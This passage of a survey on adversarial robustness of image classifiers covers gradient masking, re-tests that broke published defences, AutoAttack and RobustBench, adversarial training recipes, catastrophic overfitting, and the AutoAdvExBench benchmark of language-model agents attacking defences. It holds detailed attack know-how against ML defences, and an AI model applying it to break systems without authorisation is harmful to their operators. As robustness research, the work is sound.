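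None of these signs can appear if the white-box attack is working properly. An iterative attack, for example, could always do at least as well as a single-step attack by taking the same step and stopping. Even the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained shows mild masking by the second sign, since Square Attack found adversarial examples that Auto-PGD missed.

The absence of warning signs is only weak evidence that a defence is robust. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* recorded every step of PGD on small networks trained to recognise clothing, and found that gradients were about equally steady from step to step on adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first wrong label distinguished these networks better.

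### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested the defences from all nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Their count is more informative than most because they didn't pick only defences that looked weak. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within each paper's own threat model. The table gives accuracy under attack for the cases with a clear original figure.

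| Defence | Data | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Five input transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | over 60% for the best | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 33% | 0% |

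Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-step scale, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding has no useful gradient, so its designers built a special attack for it and also trained against that attack. A BPDA attack that replaced each jump from zero to one with a smooth ramp was much stronger. Against it, the encoding combined with adversarial training had an accuracy well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone, probably because the network had learned to resist only a weak attack.

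The designers of random resizing had considered an attack that covers many random draws but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero by averaging over draws, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a trained generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's images, so a perfect version of the defence would have left them unchanged. The real version finds the closest image only approximately, and this unintended error made the attack fail. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of MNIST digits.

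Two defences performed as claimed, and both used adversarial training. One was the PGD method of Mądry and colleagues. The other was cascade adversarial training, whose designers had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only about 16% accuracy at half the usual perturbation budget.

### When defenders test adaptively and still get it wrong

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues explained in their 2019 guidelines that standard attacks can't replace adaptive ones, because researchers have tuned the standard attacks and their default settings only on existing defences. These attacks may well work badly on a new defence, so resisting them is necessary but is only weak evidence of robustness.

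By 2020 many designers were running adaptive attacks on their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen such defences from ICLR and two other major conferences and broke them all. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need tuning to the defence. They chose the thirteen to illustrate a range of strategies, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field, but it does show that a defender's own adaptive test can be far too weak.

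Detectors, which try to recognise and reject adversarial images, did no better. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten they tested, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined defences that run an optimisation for each new image, either to clean the image or to adjust the network. None was significantly more robust than the static model it started from. Some were less robust and also needed more computation for each prediction. Croce and colleagues still thought the idea promising and published advice on how to test it.

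### AutoAttack

A tailored attack takes expert time, so most new defences would never get one. Croce and Hein therefore assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, one run.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted version of the difference-of-logits ratio, run once for each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, the minimum-norm attack, also run for nine classes.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

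The three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. A model fails on an image if any of the four attacks finds an adversarial example. Combining the attacks helps because each performs badly on some models, but rarely on the same ones as the others. The table shows robust accuracy on four CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | Original paper | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
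|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| A 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

Testing the model by Pang and colleagues with only the cross-entropy attack would have given a robust accuracy of 89.5%, when the true figure is zero. Targeted Auto-PGD was the most dependable of the four attacks, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best. Each of the others was at least 59 points behind on at least one model.

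In 2020 Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without randomness, 48 scored lower than in their original papers, 13 by more than ten points and 8 by more than thirty. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used PGD with 180 restarts. Croce and Hein also tested randomised models under nine combinations of model and budget, and scores fell by more than ten points in seven. The sample leaves out papers whose authors didn't reply or couldn't supply a model, and those may well have been less reliable.

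Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. It is a fixed procedure, so it isn't tailored to each defence, and designers can overfit to it as they can to any other benchmark.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a program that searches combinations of known techniques for the one that works best against a given defence, instead of running a fixed set of attacks as AutoAttack does. In tests on 24 defences, it was clearly stronger than AutoAttack against ten, finding 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples, and about as strong or stronger against the rest. This weakens the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, though the program can only recombine techniques that people have already invented.

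### RobustBench and its corrected scores

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. It accepts only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and run no optimisation loop during prediction. These rules exclude the designs that most often defeat gradient attacks by accident. The CIFAR-10 table lists each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest robust accuracy under any attack on record, and ranks models by the latter. It also marks some AutoAttack results as potentially unreliable.

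For most of the 98 defended models, the two figures are the same or differ by a few hundredths of a percentage point, but for four they differ by more than half a point. One of these four is the k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps as the image changes. AutoAttack had already cut its robust accuracy from 52.4% to 18.50%, and thirty restarts of Square Attack, combined with Auto-PGD, lowered it to 7.40%. On another network of this type, a tailored attack reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%.

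The other three models each add a component to a network already on the leaderboard, so each can be compared directly with the original network. MeanSparse removes small deviations of a network's internal features from their average. The neural-ODE model adds a block that solves a differential equation and is designed to return slightly disturbed features to a stable point.

| Addition | Original network, best known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
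|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural-ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition made its network more robust when measured with AutoAttack, but slightly less robust when measured with the best known attack. The improved attacks were simple. One applied BPDA to the MeanSparse step, and the other made perturbations on the original network and transferred them to the version with the neural-ODE block. RobustBench marks the AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable for the neural-ODE and k-winners-take-all models but not for MeanSparse, so the mark doesn't catch every case. The two attacks give matching figures for many models, mostly plain adversarially trained networks. AutoAttack seems accurate for those, but a good AutoAttack score is much weaker evidence of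 robustness for a network with an unusual component.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

In August 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise, and passes them together through one network. Separate small classifiers make predictions from many of the network's layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines them. CrossMax rescales the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then takes the third-highest score for each class. An attacker should therefore have to fool several layers at once.

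The reported robust accuracy was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, which would have rivalled the best adversarially trained networks. The perturbations also looked meaningful. An attack that started from a blank image and targeted the class "cat" produced an image with cat-like features, as happens with networks that really are robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested the original evaluation. They altered the classifier's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack code. It found one in only 60% of cases, so the attack was too weak to support the claim. They then trained the defence with its public code and improved the attack in stages, on 100 test images:

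| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Every technique in the table was years old. Adversarial images made against a version without CrossMax, then transferred to the full defence, cut the remaining accuracy by more than a third on both datasets, so much of CrossMax's protection had come from hiding the gradient. With so few test images, each figure could be off by several points, but not by fifty. Adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks from 2019 and 2020 had already kept 19% to 28% accuracy under AutoAttack.

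The first version of this re-test wrongly reported almost no robustness. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack had exceeded its perturbation budget. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Two rounds could therefore change a pixel value by about 16 grey levels, four by about 31, and twenty, in principle, by up to 160. The attackers acknowledged the mistake and issued the corrected figures above. They now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program, which would have exposed the error.

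Fort also disputes the conclusion. Using a stronger model that drew on all 54 layers of the network, and an attack that stayed within the budget, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. This is compatible with the corrected result because the models differed. However, the figure comes from the defence's own designer and is still less than half the original 48%. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see, not just what the model predicts. At a lecture, an audience was shown an attacked picture of a house and a short list of classes, and most chose "road", as the model had. If this were common, benchmarks would be counting some reasonable answers as errors, but two pictures and a short list of options are too little evidence to tell how common it is.

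### A defence from 2026

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* trains image classifiers by trial and error. The network guesses a label, sometimes at random, and gets a reward if the guess is right. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained this way had 56% accuracy under PGD attacks, compared with 5% for classifiers trained the ordinary way.

This result shows several classic signs of gradient masking. The ℓ2 budget was 7, enough to change every pixel value by 32 grey levels, and a working attack of that size should succeed on nearly every image. In a transfer test, perturbations computed on the network itself reduced its accuracy to 48.8%, while those computed on an ordinarily trained network reduced it to 8.3%. Under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the new network kept 16.7% accuracy and the ordinary one 15.4%, and under Square Attack they were practically equal.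 The paper reaches the same conclusion, that this kind of training makes adversarial examples harder to find with gradients but doesn't remove them.

The paper makes a stronger claim for combining the method with adversarial training. Under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the combination kept 36.3% accuracy, compared with 24.9% for adversarial training alone. Under Square Attack, the figures were 32.4% and 19.6%. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so the second gain may be partly real. But the combined network also shows the main warning sign of disrupted gradients, since perturbations computed on the network itself left 46.9% accuracy and those from an adversarially trained substitute left 22.6%. The paper describes AutoAttack as adaptive, yet lists attacks designed specifically for these networks as future work. Until someone tries them on this network, which is known to disrupt gradients,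 the reported gain is only an upper bound.

### Why adversarial training survived

Adversarial training with PGD has been tested in all of these ways. No attack recorded on RobustBench has lowered the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues more than three percentage points below the published figure. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still described the method as empirically robust, though with serious limitations.

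Adversarial training held up partly because it adds nothing for an attacker to bypass. The classifier is an ordinary network with different weights, and its gradients still lead to adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues note that their attacks succeeded on some images, about as often as Mądry and colleagues had said they would. They also note that Mądry and colleagues had already checked for all five warning signs. The training also works against gradient masking. If the network's gradients become less useful to a weak attack, a strong one will still find adversarial examples, and the next update will train on them.

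This protection is only as good as the attack used in training, as thermometer encoding and the FGSM-trained networks showed. Calling a defence "adversarial training" doesn't guarantee that it is robust either. Croce and Hein tested four variants, including adversarial interpolation, with published accuracies under attack of between 57% and 69% on CIFAR-10. Their accuracies fell by 23 to 32 points in the test, to below that of the original method. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy came within four points of the published figure for all four, so a designer who had tested only with cross-entropy would have had little reason to doubt the results. The other attacks in the set produced the much lower accuracies.

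The defence by Mądry and colleagues also survived re-testing partly because its claim was modest. They never claimed that their CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on more than about half the images, while many of the defences that later failed had claimed far more.

### Letting AI systems do the re-testing

Over thirty peer-reviewed defences have turned out to be ineffective, but hundreds more have never been attacked by an expert. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could carry out such attacks. They narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code and got 46 of them running. This gave 51 programs to attack, because some papers contain several defences or have several implementations. They added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, rewritten to be short and clear.

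The AI agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a budget, and must return altered images. It first runs the classifier, then makes it differentiable, tries FGSM, and finally extends FGSM to an iterative attack. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its clean accuracy.

In the ICML version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercise defences but only 37% of the real ones. Success on the exercises did not reliably predict success on the real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real defences, while Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%.

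Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. In the earlier version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real classifiers to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Masked gradients also stopped them. Finding a fix for these takes expertise, and the agent never correctly identified one when the gradient existed but didn't help the attack.

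A score of 100% may be impossible, since some defences really do keep more than half their clean accuracy. The PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues just does so, with 44.0% robust and 87.1% clean accuracy. The published scores are from 2025 models, and coding agents have improved greatly since then. Current ones would probably break more of the real defences, at least those where the obstacle was old or untidy code. Cost is not an obstacle, since an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in the earlier version.

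## Benchmark experiments on adversarial training recipes

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD in 2017 classifies 44% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. By 2024 the best adversarially trained network on the main leaderboard reached almost 74%. Most of the rise came from more training images, larger networks and longer training, and the rest from new training losses.

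### CIFAR-10 scores since 2017

The table shows the main steps on RobustBench as of April 2026. Each score is the lowest robust accuracy recorded under any attack. WRN-34-10 is a WideResNet, a type of convolutional network, with 34 layers that are ten times as wide as in the basic design.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Training | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0.0% | Ordinary | WRN-28-10 |
| 2017 | 44.04% | PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | WRN-34-10 |
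| 2019 | 53.08% | TRADES | WRN-34-10 |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Extra unlabelled photographs | WRN-28-10 |
| 2020 | 65.87% | Extra photographs, larger network, new settings | WRN-70-16 |
| 2023 | 70.69% | 50 million synthetic images | WRN-70-16 |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic images | WRN-94-16 |

TRADES added nine points without a larger network, though stopping training at a better moment may explain some of the gain. Carmon and colleagues then added about 500,000 unlabelled photographs and used an ordinary classifier to predict their labels. Their network was shallower than the one in TRADES, so its size can't explain the six-point gain.

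The 2020 recipe, by Gowal and colleagues, combined a larger network, a smoother activation function and averaged weights. RobustBench also lists a WRN-28-10 that they trained with extra photographs, which scores 62.76%. This is about three points higher than Carmon and colleagues' network of the same size, so the new settings added about three points, and the larger network added another three. The extra photographs mattered more than either change, since the WRN-70-16 from the same paper reaches only 57.14% without them.

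In 2023 Wang, Pang and colleagues kept the network the same size and replaced the extra photographs with synthetic images, which raised the score by almost five points. The last step in the table is the hardest to attribute because it combines four changes whose effects can't be separated using the leaderboard. According to *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), the 2024 recipe used six times as many synthetic images, a better image generator, a larger network and 10,000 epochs of training instead of 2,000. (An epoch is normally one pass through the training set.)

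### Robust overfitting

Ordinary training can usually run for a long time without harming accuracy on test images, but adversarial training often can't. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines, even as the loss on attacked training images continues to fall. They observed this robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a set of photographed house numbers. Clean accuracy stays stable while robustness declines, so tracking it alone doesn't reveal the problem.

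The simplest remedy is early stopping. The trainer sets some images aside, attacks them after every epoch, and keeps the version of the network that classifies them most accurately. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training with early stopping matched nearly all the improved training methods published up to then. Their network scores 53.42% on RobustBench, against 53.08% for the TRADES network, which is half as wide. A new loss can therefore look better than it is if the PGD baseline was trained for too long.

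Weight averaging is a second remedy. The trainer keeps a running average of the weights, w̄, and after every update sets

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w.

The trainer then uses w̄ as the final network. With this setting the average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, with PGD both with and without averaging:

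| Data | PGD | PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.3% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.4% | 26.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.0% | 19.8% |

These are accuracies under AutoAttack, and both versions used early stopping. Averaging lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by three points. The comparison may not completely isolate the effect of averaging, because Pan and Yao also say they applied averaging and softened labels to every method, which can't be true of the first column.

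Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the image. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient at the shifted weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours networks whose loss stays low when the weights change a little. On RobustBench, AWP scores 56.17% with a WRN-34-10, three points above TRADES with the same architecture. On a smaller network, *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists AWP at 50.1% on CIFAR-10 and 25.2% on CIFAR-100, close to the figures for PGD with averaging.

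Data augmentation, which varies the training images, often adds little robustness. CutMix, for example, replaces part of an image with part of another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the areas (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, *Adversarial Training*, 2024). Rice and colleagues found that no augmentation they tried did significantly better on its own than early stopping. Rebuffi and colleagues reported in 2021 that augmentation does help when combined with weight averaging. The gain is small when extra photographs are already available, and their WRN-70-16 with CutMix and extra photographs scores 66.56%, 0.7 points above the 2020 network. On the CIFAR-100 list of RobustBench, AutoAugment, a learned augmentation policy, raises one recipe's score from 31.91% to 32.52%.

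Changes to the network itself often look more effective under PGD than under AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a small module that rescales a network's internal features. On a ResNet-18, the module raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 49.1% to 58.7%, but accuracy under AutoAttack only from 44.3% to 47.3%. An older module in the same comparison raised PGD accuracy by about one percentage point and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by about the same amount.

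### Synthetic training images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then create new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The diffusion models in the CIFAR-10 recipes learned from the same 50,000 training images as the classifier, but they generate so many variations that the classifier can't memorise them, which reduces robust overfitting.

Wu and colleagues varied the mixture in each batch while training a vision transformer for 1,000 epochs. They measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD:

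| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The network trained without real photographs did almost as well as the one trained on the best mixture of real and synthetic images. Clean accuracy rose along with robustness, so the shortage of images had been limiting both.

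The quality of the synthetic images matters as well as the number. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with 100 million of them and reached 66.10%. Two years later, Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.69% with half as many images from a better diffusion model. Wu and colleagues list the same architecture, batch size and number of epochs for both results, so the better generator probably accounts for most of the difference.

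Pan and Yao warn that huge synthetic datasets blur the boundary between training and test data and may inflate robustness scores. Although the generator hasn't seen the test images, it can produce many pictures that closely resemble them, and the gain in robustness may be smaller on photographs from another source. Pan and Yao therefore ban synthetic data from their benchmark.

A diffusion model's internal features can also help train a robust classifier. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, add a term to the training loss that is lower when the classifier's internal features for an attacked image resemble the diffusion model's features for the clean image. The diffusion model stays fixed during training and is not used afterwards. They report better clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, on top of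 the gain from synthetic images. A simple classifier built directly on the diffusion features withstood small perturbations better than a standard network but was much less robust than an adversarially trained one.

### Larger networks and transformers

RobustBench contains two sets of networks that differ mainly in size, because their designers used the same recipe and the same amount of synthetic data for each:

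| Synthetic images | PreActResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | WRN-106-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% | 64.58% |
| 100 million (Gowal and colleagues) | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% | – |

The WRN-70-16 has about seven times as many parameters as the WRN-28-10 (267 million against 36 million) and gains about three points. Another 36 layers add only 0.4 points. Since the WRN-70-16 is both deeper and wider than the WRN-28-10, these figures don't show whether depth or width matters more. In the 2020 experiments without extra photographs, a network with 34 very wide layers scored 56.82%, nearly as much as the 57.14% of the WRN-70-16, so depth alone seems to help little when data are scarce.

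Convolutional networks long held the top places on CIFAR-10, while transformers led on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues suspected that transformers merely needed more images. They trained vision transformers on the 50 million synthetic images that Wang, Pang and colleagues had released:

| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 70.69% |
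| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 74.97% |

The smaller transformer did slightly better than a WideResNet, a type of convolutional network, that was three times its size. But about half of that lead came from a different setting of the TRADES trade-off factor. With the WideResNet's setting, the transformer scored 70.98%. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also mattered. With the usual WideResNet optimiser, the transformer's clean accuracy was only 75%, while using the transformer's optimiser on a WideResNet made almost no difference. Training the larger transformer five times as long raised its score by nearly three points, more than switching architecture had.

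The large transformer scores 74.97%, which is higher than every corrected score on RobustBench, though RobustBench doesn't list this model. The figure comes from AutoAttack alone, but AutoAttack is usually accurate for plain networks like this one. On CIFAR-100, the same design reaches 44.07%, compared with 42.66% for the best WideResNet.

The results in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) are harder to compare. The method adds random noise to each image and smooths it before classification, in both training and use. One passage reports beating the previous best robust accuracy by 0.6 points, but the abstract ranks the method second under AutoAttack and third overall. Adding the noise and smoothing to a smaller network, a WRN-28-4, raised its accuracy under standard AutoAttack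 from 58.3% to 67.2%. When the attack averaged its gradients over the noise, accuracy fell to 62.4%. More than half the apparent gain came from the noise interfering with the attack, and the remaining four points may shrink further under an attack designed for this defence.

### Free and fast training

PGD training multiplies the computation several times over, so researchers have looked for ways to get the same robustness with one attack step or none. "Free" training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, gets the attack from a calculation that training needs anyway. One backward pass through the network can yield the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels together. The method works as follows:

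1. Run a batch with its current perturbation and compute both gradients.
2. Use one to update the weights and the other to update the perturbation.
3. Repeat with the same batch, for example eight times, and then move on.

Dividing the number of epochs by eight keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training. Each image still gets eight attack steps in a row, but the weights change between them, so the network always trains on perturbations computed using slightly older weights.

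"Fast" training (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returns to FGSM but starts from a random point within the budget. With a budget of 8 grey levels, the attack moves each value by a random amount between −8 and 8, takes one step of 10 levels in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the result to the budget. If the gradient is positive, a start at −5 ends at 5, and a start at 3 ends at 8. Every value therefore moves 2 to 8 levels in the harmful direction, and the random start makes the pattern vary each time.

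Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty adversarial training methods and used each to train a ResNet-18 three times, without extra data. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Training time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 117 min |
| Free | 44.3% | 21.8% | 33 min |
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 33 min |
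| Fast (FGSM with random start) | 43.1% | 21.4% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 94 min |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 49 min |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 43 min |

Free training matches plain PGD in less than a third of the time. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step methods come within half a point of PGD with averaging in well under half the time. The one-step methods also use averaging, so this comparison is fairer than one with plain PGD. Results for NuAT, which penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and attacked images, show that a ranking on one dataset may not hold on another.

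The FGSM network lost its robustness later in training, a weakness of one-step training that these figures don't show. Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, so the FGSM network's 37% comes from a version saved before this happened.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Plain FGSM training seems to go well for many epochs and then fails abruptly. In Pan's (2026) CIFAR-10 runs, reported in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, this happened between epochs 19 and 21. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch, while the network continued to withstand FGSM. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts this sudden failure with robust overfitting, in which the decline is gradual.

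Pan repeated the training and saved the network every few batches. Most of the collapse took only 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine of the angle between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero. The training attack was then no longer effective, and the network was in effect training on clean images with harmless noise. A weak test would have missed the collapse, since accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86%.

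Researchers have proposed several causes:

- One-step attacks that backfire. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, traces the collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, which fail to mislead the network they target. Training on them distorts the decision boundary, and this produces more of them.
- Shortcuts. Lin also finds that the network comes to depend on shortcuts that defeat the one-step attack without real robustness. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares this with a backdoor, with the FGSM pattern as the trigger. The idea resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues saw in 2016.
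- Lost features. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. The same kind of forgetting, but slower, accompanies robust overfitting.
- Drifting weights. Pan argues that the training loss barely changes along the path to the collapsed network, so nothing pulls the weights back.

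These explanations are compatible because they describe the same event in the images, the features and the weights. Pan's evidence for drift comes from evaluating weights along a straight line between the averaged weights and the current ones. After the collapse, the loss on FGSM images varied by at most 7.5% along this line, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its value. This explains why training doesn't recover, but not why the weights began drifting in that direction.

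Most fixes are meant to keep the one-step attack effective. *SORA* (2026) groups many of them by strategy, such as adding randomness or adapting the step size. A random start helps, but in Lin's experiments with a budget of 16/255, training with one still collapsed in the ninth epoch. N-FGSM uses stronger noise and doesn't clip the result, as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) explains. GradAlign penalises the network when the gradients at an image and at a nearby random point have different directions, but this needs much more computation. Other methods start from perturbations left over from earlier epochs. Some fixes are unreliable. In Pan and Yao's test, ELLE averaged 32% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, which suggests that one run collapsed.

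Pan's own fix uses the averaged weights. Weights from a collapse that takes 75 batches make up less than 4% of the average, so the averaged network stays robust at first. When accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value, the method replaces the current weights with the average and continues training. The timing of this reset is critical. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and final accuracy was 7.9%.

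Pan combined this reset with a new one-step training loss. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none collapsed with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack with the reset averaged 50.45%, level with PGD with averaging, and training took about half as long. On CIFAR-100 the method reached 27.2%, slightly above PGD with averaging, though the reset was never triggered.

Four runs are too few to show that the problem has gone, since Pan calculates that they are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. One collapsed network kept a high PGD score on the held-out images, so the method would not have detected the collapse. The reset also does not fix plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with the weights.

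### ImageNet and pretraining

ImageNet experiments normally use a budget of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget, so the scores are not directly comparable. The images are also much larger, so each attack step in training takes a lot of computation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) therefore used only two steps of Auto-PGD per update. This takes 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training, by the count used earlier for PGD training.

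The experiments started with a network already trained to classify clean images well, instead of one with random weights. Pretraining produced more robust networks. It also made heavy augmentation useful, especially in longer training, although earlier work had advised against such augmentation.

Their other change was to the first layers. Modern networks often begin by cutting the image into patches and shrinking it sharply in one step. Singh and colleagues replaced this with several small convolutions that shrink it gradually:

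| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 72.4% | 48.6% |
| With gradual first layers | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| ViT-S (transformer) | 69.2% | 44.0% |
| With gradual first layers | 72.5% | 48.1% |

The change helped the transformer far more and narrowed the robustness gap between the two types of network from 4.6 points to 1.4, so much of that gap came from how they read in the image. Testing the trained networks on larger versions of the images also raised robust accuracy, up to a certain size, even though a larger image gives the attacker more values to change.

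Larger networks have since far exceeded these scores. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists a large transformer, Swin-L, with 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. This model includes MeanSparse, the addition whose CIFAR-10 scores fell by two to three points when attackers worked around it, so the ImageNet figure may be too high as well. It is also now normal to start from pretrained networks. Huang and colleagues begin their ImageNet training from DINOv3, a set of networks pretrained on unlabelled images, and add 4 million synthetic images.

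### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

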